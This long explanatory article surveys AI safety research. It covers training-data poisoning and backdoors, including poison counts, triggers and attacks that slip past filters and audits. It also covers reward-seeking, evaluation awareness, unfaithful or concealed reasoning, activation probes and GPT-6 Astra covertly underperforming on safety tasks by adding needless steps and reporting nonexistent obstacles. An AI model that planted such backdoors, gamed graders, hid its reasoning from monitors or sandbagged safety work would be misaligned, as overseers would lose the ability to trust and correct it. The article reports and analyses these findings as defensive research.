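Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others accelerate too. The concern is reasonable and applies to any company that measures itself this way, because the data that best explain an acceleration are also the most useful to a rival. But Anthropic could have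 shown the full report to a government body or a second group of evaluators without publishing it.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. In a separate review published the same day, it criticised its host, Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

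### Can the measures form one trend line?

OpenAI could not simply average hours, dollars and opinions, because they have no common unit. It could compare how fast each is growing, but such measures can differ too widely for an average to be meaningful. At Anthropic, staff reported a twelvefold gain, the amount of code rose eightfold, and the models improved about twice as fast.

The measures also share some of their errors. When a new model excites the staff, they use it more and rate it higher in surveys, so spending and survey results can rise together even if the model is no better for research. Time horizon doesn't depend on staff enthusiasm, so a rise in all three is better evidence than two surveys that agree, but OpenAI would first need harder tasks to make time horizon useful again.

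METR's approach can be used to check the others. OpenAI could record use, survey answers and test results each month, then see which best predicted how much its next model improved. But a company trains only a few major models a year, so it would have very few data points, and the relationship might change as agents took over new kinds of work. Choosing which models to count is another source of error. When Epoch AI looks for acceleration in AI capabilities, it prepares its data in four different ways to check whether the choice affects the result.

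A rough trend may be enough for OpenAI's purpose, which was to guide investment in alignment and security before its models reached the danger thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. For that decision, noticing early that the pace has risen matters more than knowing whether it rose by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5, since either would leave less time for safety work than the company had planned.

In its September report, OpenAI argued that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. METR's review of Anthropic's August report suggests that publication alone would not be enough, because a company can understate in public how much AI has sped up its research. METR could detect this only because it had also seen the private version of the report and the internal data.

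## How can poisoned training data give a model a hidden objective, and what defends against it?

OpenAI also wanted the new researcher to protect its training data from attackers who might tamper with it to give a model a hidden objective, though it later dropped this task from the listing. Researchers have shown that a small amount of tampered data can plant a simple behaviour. They have also planted something close to an objective, but that seems to take more data.

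### How tampered data changes a model

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. After each batch, a program adjusts the model's weights to make the real continuation more likely. In the later stages, called post-training, developers use smaller sets of example conversations and tasks to turn the model into an assistant. Most of the model's behaviour comes from these many small adjustments rather than from hand-written rules, so anyone who can change the data can influence how the model behaves.

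Suppose a few training documents pair an unusual phrase with an unusual response. The model learns to link the two, and little in the rest of the data weakens the link because the phrase rarely appears there. Researchers call this learned link a backdoor and the phrase its trigger. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

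A hidden objective is broader than a backdoor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, uses "secret loyalty" to mean that a model advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. Such a model may not need a fixed trigger, and it could advance those interests in different ways depending on the situation. A secret loyalty is closer than a backdoor to what OpenAI described, but most experiments so far have been on backdoors.

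### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the clean text and trained each combination three times.

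The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after the trigger, a harmless behaviour that the team could measure without any post-training. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens.

In fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The planted behaviour in this case was complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

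The pretraining result covers only gibberish, which is a much simpler behaviour than pursuing an aim, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. Anthropic also pointed out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into a company's training data. Someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could just make that page longer. The low number of poisoned documents is therefore weaker evidence that real attacks are easy than it first appears.

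### What later experiments added

Backdoors also work in somewhat larger models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied a harmless backdoor, planted during pretraining, that made models of up to 24 billion parameters switch language. The trigger largely activated the same internal components that the models normally use to represent the output language, so a search for a separate, suspicious-looking component could miss the backdoor.

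In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether working agents would run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared, a more dangerous planted behaviour. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of that text poisoned, and then used only clean data to train the models to operate a computer. They gave each finished agent 32 attempts at every test prompt. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, ran the program at least once on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest.

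These are generous measures of success. If attempts were independent and all prompts equally susceptible, an agent that ran the program on 8% of attempts would score about 93%. The type of trigger also mattered a lot. The largest model scored only 10.5% when the trigger was an artificial string instead of ordinary text.

At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, far more than in the 250-document study. But the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier study's 420,000. Post-training on clean data therefore doesn't guarantee safety, even when the amount of poison is small.

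Lamerton and Roger (2026) came closer to giving a model a hidden objective in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters to favour one politician by encouraging extreme acts, but only in users who already held extreme views that would help that politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable test conversations at all three model sizes, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. The models learned it much more slowly than a simple backdoor, which reached nearly 100% after fewer than 1,000 examples. A complex aim probably requires more poisoned data, so the developer has more of it to find.

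### When models train their successors

Under recursive self-improvement, the models themselves can also be a source of bad data. A model that writes training examples, grades answers or programs the data filters could pass on a fault accidentally or deliberately. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, include misaligned models among the possible attackers. They thought that models at the time probably could not tamper with a successor's training this way, but that later ones soon might.

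Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note, argues that poisoning could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. A model secretly loyal to an attacker could then make its successors loyal too. One successful attack would be enough unless the company caught the problem before the compromised model took over much of the work of looking for it.

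OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of accidental inheritance in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and other creatures more and more often. One cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, because it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

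The habit then spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it was using to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it warned that reusing a model's own answers as training data can reinforce such a habit. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. If development speeds up, more successors will start training before researchers have traced a fault in the current model. A slight tendency to write weaker security code might also be harder to notice than mentions of goblins.

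### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could search its data for the word "goblin", but some traits leave no such obvious sign. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports on experiments, first released in 2025 and published in Nature in April 2026, in which one model passed a trait to another through data that never mentioned it. The researchers called this subliminal learning. They prompted GPT-4.1 to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed any reference to owls and trained a second model on the numbers. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, against 12% for models trained on a neutral model's numbers.

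Models trained this way also picked up more worrying traits, and one proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity. The effect typically occurred when both models came from the same underlying model. One explanation is that two models with the same starting weights change in similar ways, so training one to imitate the numbers the other produces also pulls it towards the other's preferences.

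Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a model named the wolf 50.4% of the time when given the same background instructions as in training, and 12.9% without them. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

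In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) then produced the effect in a small model while training all its weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. They also found weak transfer between different models. The table shows how often a trained model's preference was stronger than that of every comparison model trained on neutral numbers, and how much the preference typically rose in those cases.

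| Relationship between the two models | Runs that beat every comparison model | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two families of larger models, but it tested only three animals in each direction and could have missed effects this small.

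Traits can also pass from one model to another through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model picked up a preference from an AI judge's scores for its answers, although it never saw any text by the judge. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work showing that backdoors can also pass between models subliminally.

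For an AI company, the risk is probably greatest when a model writes or grades the training data for a later version built on the same base. A successor pretrained from fresh random weights should inherit much less this way. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer who reviewed the Nature paper, told Live Science he thought accidents were more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. OpenAI mentioned only "threat actors" in this part of its listing, so a researcher who followed the wording strictly would not have studied accidents.

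### Provenance and access controls

The earliest defence is to control who can change the data and record where it came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the data where nobody can overwrite it, requiring several people to approve each change, and regularly checking the data against stored digital fingerprints. They also want companies to record which model wrote each synthetic example, which would help prevent subliminal transfer.

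These controls can stop an insider or hacker from adding examples after the company has vetted the data, and the records help investigators trace a fault to its origin. They do not help when the company itself collects a poisoned web page, because a correct record of the page's address does not show that its content is poisoned. They also do not help when a trusted model with an undetected flaw writes the examples.

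The case for these controls rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and the controls are expensive. A full history of a training run could include the weights and data at every step, and Banerjee and Aarne expect storing it all to be a major bottleneck. In January 2026 Forethought suspected that AI companies could not reliably stop someone from replacing a deployed model with another. An attacker who could do that would not need to poison any data.

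### Filtering

Filters catch crudely poisoned data well. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on a standard backdoor dataset in *Phantom Transfer*. One looked for unusual word frequencies and the other used an AI judge, and each caught every poisoned example.

The team then tested a subtler attack based on subliminal learning, which hid a favourable attitude towards a person, country or religion in ordinary-looking answers. Neither filter caught more than 6% of the examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack and its target. The filters had wrongly flagged clean data at similar rates, so they were almost useless here. Having another model rewrite every answer usually weakened the effect but did not reliably remove it. In all, the attack survived 11 defences applied to the data and worked across different model families.

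For this attack, unlike the backdoors in the 250-document study, the percentage of poisoned data mattered more than the count. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples was as effective as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. An outsider would struggle to supply 40% of a company's fine-tuning data, but a model that writes most of its successor's examples could easily do so.

Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to plant 250,000, which would be a tiny share of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. They present this as a weakness of filters, but the filter would still help, because planting 250,000 documents is much harder than planting 250. The calculation also assumes that each document has an independent chance of getting through. An attacker who found one form of text that passed the filter might get all of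 their documents through.

False alarms matter too, since wrongly removing 1% of 100 trillion tokens would discard a trillion tokens of useful text.

Some evidence suggests that the monitors OpenAI proposed in its listing could work. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate random samples of their training conversations. It identified poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms than when they made up a larger share. The poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, which made them easier to spot than the answers in *Phantom Transfer*.

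Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects it. The defender's advantage shrinks if the attacker is an insider or a model that can first test the text against the developer's own filters.

### Monitoring training

Companies routinely save copies of a model during training and record its error rate. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a sudden jump in the error rate would expose someone who had damaged the weights directly. Poisoned data doesn't necessarily cause such a jump. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

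Testing the pretrained models for the backdoor would not have helped much either, even with the right trigger, because the attack rarely worked until post-training taught the models the format in which agents receive instructions. A company that tested only the pretrained model could have wrongly declared it safe.

*BackFlush* (2026) describes a more specialised method, which periodically trains saved copies of the model on clean data and looks for unusual shifts in their weights. It reports that this and similar methods work only under constrained conditions.

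### Testing the finished model

Tests of the finished model can catch a fault whatever its source, but testers have to know roughly what to look for. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning their loyal models or prompting them to reveal their loyalty. None of the methods detected it when the auditors did not know which politician the model favoured, even if they knew what kind of conversation would bring out the loyalty. When they knew the politician's name, they detected it 0% to 17% of the time, depending on the model and the method.

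Direct questioning did better against the simpler version of the attack in *Phantom Transfer*. An AI judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned model, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Detection was substantially worse when the planted attitude appeared only after a trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for backdoor triggers in a model's weights without running the model. The method recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but for none of the 16 made by an attacker who had adapted to the method. Reading a model's activations might reveal more.

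### Training the behaviour away

A developer who suspects a backdoor can keep training the model on clean data to try to remove it. In the 250-document study, further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch language. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on examples of preferred and rejected answers deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But the same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged.

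The difference may come from what the clean examples covered. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, the attackers tampered with examples of refusing harmful requests, and the later training was also about harmlessness, so it probably worked directly against the planted behaviour. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the later training was about safe conversation, while the backdoor affected computer commands.

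Training against the bad behaviour can also backfire. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which adversarial training, meaning training on inputs chosen to provoke the behaviour, sometimes hid a backdoor instead of removing it. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell which has happened, because the model looks normal either way. Forethought suggests planting several known backdoors, training them out, and seeing whether the unknown one disappears too. Researchers could test this safely by having one team plant a backdoor in a model and another team try to remove it.

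## How can experiments show whether a model is misaligned?

A misaligned model may behave well whenever someone is checking, so watching what it does is not enough. Experiments on models' behaviour and tools for reading their activations, both among the research areas in OpenAI's listing, could help. Researchers have made progress on both, but neither can yet show that a model is safe to trust.

### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

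Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader might be a set of software tests or another AI model. Developers hope the model learns to do the task, but it could instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model that does this a reward-seeker.

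A reward-seeker behaves just like a model that is trying to help as long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want. Further training can't remove the reward-seeking, because both models get the same scores. They behave differently only when the grader is missing or wrong, which is when developers are least able to check the model's behavior.

A model may also recognise a test. In a November study, OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. These figures exclude any suspicion the models did not write down.

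Google's Gemini 4 Argon also recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz quotes the model rejecting a "compiler hijack", an attack on the software that turns code into a working program, because Argon would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon made the right choice, but its reason would not apply if it expected no one to find out.

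A model that recognises a test might have behaved worse elsewhere, but recognition alone doesn't prove that it would have. Anthropic chooses the main case studies for its audits from runs in which the model never mentions an evaluation, but admits that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness of being tested.

The same doubt applies to scores for reward hacking, or exploiting a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the testing company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A difference that large matters when choosing a model for real work, but a low rate could come from a model that is trying to do the task or from one that has learned which shortcuts graders punish.

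Bad behaviour can be ambiguous too, because a model that takes a shortcut may not realise it is taking one. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs where they had cheated. In 291 runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the cheating in these 404 runs, which make up 59% of the total.

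Some of those agents may still have misunderstood what the user would accept. A prompt that drew attention to validity reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's cheating by 8.9 percentage points, with smaller and less certain reductions for three other models. If misunderstanding were the main cause of the cheating, a clearer instruction would probably have reduced it more.

### Training a model to have a known flaw

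To judge a method for finding misalignment, researchers need to know which models are misaligned. So they train a model to have a particular flaw and see whether the method finds it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained to favour one politician are an example.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a blind audit that Anthropic carried out using a model organism. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in the AI graders that companies use to train chatbots, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing graders. They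 also trained it not to reveal that aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the aim was, and three of them found it. Between them, these three searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and examined the model's activations. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. One team's failure is weak evidence by itself, but Lamerton and Roger's auditors also failed when they questioned their models, unless they already knew the politician's name.

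The audit was easier than a real one because the teams knew there was probably something to find, and because the training data contained documents that openly described the errors the model was exploiting. A model that became a reward-seeker through ordinary reinforcement learning might have no such documents in its training data. The result shows that these methods can find a hidden objective, but gives little idea of how often they would miss one.

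### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking that nobody had deliberately introduced. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. If a model seeks high scores, changing its beliefs about what earns them should change its behaviour.

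The simplest way to do this would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. But a capable model may recognise that as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one of the paper's examples. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained one copy of the model on documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty.
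2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
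| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The copy of the later version that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91% of the time. Comparing it with the other copy shows that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A tester who saw only the first copy would have missed this and thought the model fairly trustworthy.

The researchers used log-odds for their main comparisons because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move. If a model does something with probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The gap in the table is about 0.7 in log-odds for the earlier version and 4.2 for the later one. This means that believing the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the later one.

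The later version might simply have given less weight to honesty, so the researchers also tested choices with no moral content, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflicting preferences did not include the grader's, the results changed comparatively little over training. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

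#### How model organisms exposed a faulty method

An earlier version of the experiment described only one party's preferences at a time. The researchers tried it on three model organisms they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, but the results did not distinguish them. For example, when the model that aimed to please the leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law and adopted the style.

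The researchers removed this ambiguity by setting two parties against each other. On a set of short programming tasks, the revised method correctly identified whom each of the three models aimed to please. If the researchers hadn't already known the models' aims, they could easily have trusted the faulty version.

They also applied the method to a copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that someone else had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training a model to cheat in one setting therefore seems to make it follow graders' preferences more in general.

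#### How far the o3 result applies

The study used versions of o3 without the safety training that OpenAI's released model had. The experiments covered coding tasks, where graders are especially prominent, and the researchers could not rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. Their method measures whether a model responds to the grader, but it cannot distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

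Other companies' training may have different effects. Google DeepMind found in an informal study that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and from fine-tuning on example answers, with reinforcement learning contributing less. Both findings could be true, since a model may acquire most of its habits early and still become more sensitive to graders later. OpenAI would still need to repeat the experiment on each of its newer models, because it could not assume that they resemble o3.

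### What written reasoning can show

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look there for a motive, and they sometimes find one. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%, so they sometimes did this without mentioning the grader.

Anthropic measured this kind of omission in April 2025 by giving models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, and the models often wrote false justifications for their choices.

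These models are now old, and checking whether the written steps mention the hint may be too strict a test. In a July 2026 paper, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

#### When training changes the evidence

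Developers could penalise a model whenever it writes about cheating, but it may then learn to keep cheating without writing about it. OpenAI saw this happen to an unreleased model in March 2025, as Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* reports.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), later described a similar effect in a small training run where the model's score could depend on what it wrote in its reasoning. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

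Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26% more at the end. The number it took silently would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while a monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement.

Google also compared this run with a similar one in which the score could no longer depend on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The comparison is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though Google did not use the first run to train any model it released.

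For this reason, Google avoids training models directly against its monitors. A company that follows this rule has to find another way to fix a fault it finds in a model's reasoning, such as correcting the training task that encouraged it.

#### Can more text make a checker worse?

Even an accurate record can mislead its reader. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of actions by GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. When it also received the full written reasoning, it missed 51%, Exame reports. The reasoning may have made the violations seem justified, but OpenAI's safety report doesn't give a cause or the number of records.

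In other tests, reading the model's reasoning exposed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the model's actions. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) calls written reasoning "a very useful tool that is worth preserving". That seems right, as long as researchers treat an incriminating passage as evidence of a problem but do not treat the absence of one as evidence of safety.

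The absence of incriminating information in a model's reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include such information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI concluded that it needed auditing techniques that examine more than the written reasoning. It had asked for such techniques in the job listing four months earlier.

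### How researchers read activations

A model's activations are lists of numbers, usually thousands at each stage of processing. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, but patterns across many of them can correspond to something recognisable, such as the language of the text. Researchers have two main tools for finding these patterns.

#### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one thing the researchers have chosen in advance. To build one that detects when a model is thinking about its grader, they would:

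1. collect some texts in which the model is reasoning about a grader and others in which it is not;
2. run the model on all of them and save its activations;
3. find the weights that best separate the two groups;
4. test the probe on texts that they did not use to build it.

Suppose a tiny model has only three activations, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and the fitting produces this formula:

score = 2*a*₁ − *a*₂ + 0.5*a*₃ − 1

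A text with activations (1.5, 0.2, 0.4) gets a score of 3 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 2. The probe converts this into a probability with 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score)), which gives 88%. Another text, with activations (0.1, 0.8, 0.6), gets a score of −1.3 and a probability of 21%. The calculation takes so little compute that a company can run it on every piece of text a model processes.

Google already uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that the probes worked best alongside a second AI model instructed to classify the same text, and that the combination used little computing power. Probes for misuse are easier to check than probes for hidden aims, because people can read a request and agree on whether it is harmful.

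#### Feature dictionaries

A probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. With a feature dictionary, they do not have to choose in advance. They train a second, simpler network to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a large collection. If **a** is the list, **d**ᵢ is a pattern and *f*ᵢ is the strength of that pattern in the text, then

**a** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

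The training penalises errors in the sum and also penalises using many patterns at once, so most strengths are zero for any given text.

For example, suppose the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and a text produces the activations (3, 2, 3). The network can rewrite these activations as three times the first pattern plus twice the second. Researchers then collect the texts in which the first pattern is strongest. If nearly all of them are about exams, marking or test scores, they might label the pattern "being graded".

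An auditor can then look up which labelled patterns are active when a model does something odd. If the pattern labelled "being graded" is strongly active while the model writes a recipe, the auditor has something to investigate that the recipe alone might not have revealed.

#### What these tools found in 2026

Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs, while Anthropic has looked for it in a model's activations. According to their paper, a monitor Anthropic used during the reinforcement learning of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the sampled episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Someone reading only the text would have seen nothing unusual in those episodes.

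The 5% figure depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary episodes, for example, about two-fifths of the episodes it flagged would be false alarms.

The second result, on Claude Fable 5, is stronger. Probes showed that the model represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from those that were hard, and the difference grew over training. Anthropic then used steering, which alters a model's activations, to weaken its representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned, so the representation had some influence on what the model did.

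### Can a reading be plausible and wrong?

The main objection to these tools is that their readings can look convincing without describing what the model is doing. If all the deceptive examples used to build a probe involve money and none of the honest ones do, researchers might mistake a money detector for a deception detector. Testing the probe on more examples from the same collection would not reveal the error.

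The Gemini probes needed both varied training data and a suitable design to work across a broad range of inputs. Researchers can collect many kinds of harmful requests, but they have very few natural examples of a model secretly pursuing its own aim. So they train probes on staged examples or model organisms, and real deception might look different inside the model.

Labels in a feature dictionary carry a similar risk. The pattern labelled "being graded" might respond to any mention of numbers out of ten, including those in film reviews. An auditor who expects to find a reward-seeker could easily accept the more interesting label. A dictionary also never reproduces the model's activations perfectly, and it may leave out information the auditor needs.

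Researchers may still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct label, because a model can represent something without acting on it. For example, a model has to represent deception to write a crime novel, but finding that representation does not show that the model is deceiving the user.

Steering, which means changing a model's activations, is a better test of whether a pattern in them affects behaviour than reading the activations is. But a large enough change can disrupt a model in many ways, so researchers need to compare it with an equally large change in a random direction. The result supports the pattern's label only if steering with that pattern has an effect that the random change doesn't.

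Researchers can be more confident when methods with different weaknesses agree. Invented documents might skew the results of a belief experiment, and a bad set of examples might skew the results of a probe, but there is little reason for those errors to make both methods flag the same models. If a model becomes more sensitive to its grader in belief experiments, and probes also show a growing representation of the grader, the agreement is less likely to be a coincidence. The published evidence comes from different models, o3 and Claude, so it does not yet include tests of any one model with both methods.

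### Do safety abilities lag behind dangerous ones?

OpenAI also wanted to know whether models' safety-relevant abilities lag behind their dangerous ones. Even a well-intentioned model could have this problem.

One reason to expect such a lag is that AI tends to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check. An attempt to break into a computer system clearly succeeds or fails, whereas experts may disagree about whether a safety experiment supports its conclusion. Companies can therefore train AI more easily in hacking than in safety research.

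To measure the lag, a researcher could pair dangerous tasks with protective ones, such as hiding a flaw in a program and finding one someone else has hidden. Skilled people would attempt both, so the researcher could compare tasks of similar length. Suppose a model's time horizon was 16 hours on the dangerous tasks and four hours on the protective ones. If the protective horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 16 hours after two doublings, so the lag would be eight months. The researcher would repeat the test on each new model to see whether the lag was growing.

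A low score on the protective tasks could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it isn't using it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was not using its full ability on safety tasks, a case Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers first noticed that the model was abandoning working solutions to these tasks, adding unnecessary steps, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or it had caused itself.

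They then built a test with matched coding tasks, some labeled as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria under the safety label and about 16% under the capabilities label. The tasks otherwise matched, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which would take it from about six percentage points to nine. GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown the problem.

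Marcus Williams wrote publicly that there was no evidence of a strategy behind the underperformance. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks "sketchy" but did not want to refuse openly. The effect of the instructions fits that explanation, since a warning to be careful might make a task seem more suspicious. Mowshowitz was more alarmed, because a model that quietly does worse safety research, for whatever reason, could leave faults in its successors.

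Astra's written reasoning did not show whether it was underperforming on purpose. The reasoning sometimes contained brief ethical doubts, but in most of the sessions that first caught the researchers' attention, it showed no obvious decision to underperform. Researchers could next train a copy of Astra on a few good solutions to the safety tasks. If the copy's score on new tasks rose sharply after so little training, Astra probably had most of the ability already.

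## How could anyone check that AI companies keep a safety agreement?

One task in OpenAI's listing, which the press overlooked, was to prototype "technical mechanisms for verifying compliance with potential future AI safety agreements". By December 2026 the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed limits on AI development, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether a company was keeping to such limits. The methods that are ready now mostly rely on people, and those that might satisfy hostile governments still need a lot of research.

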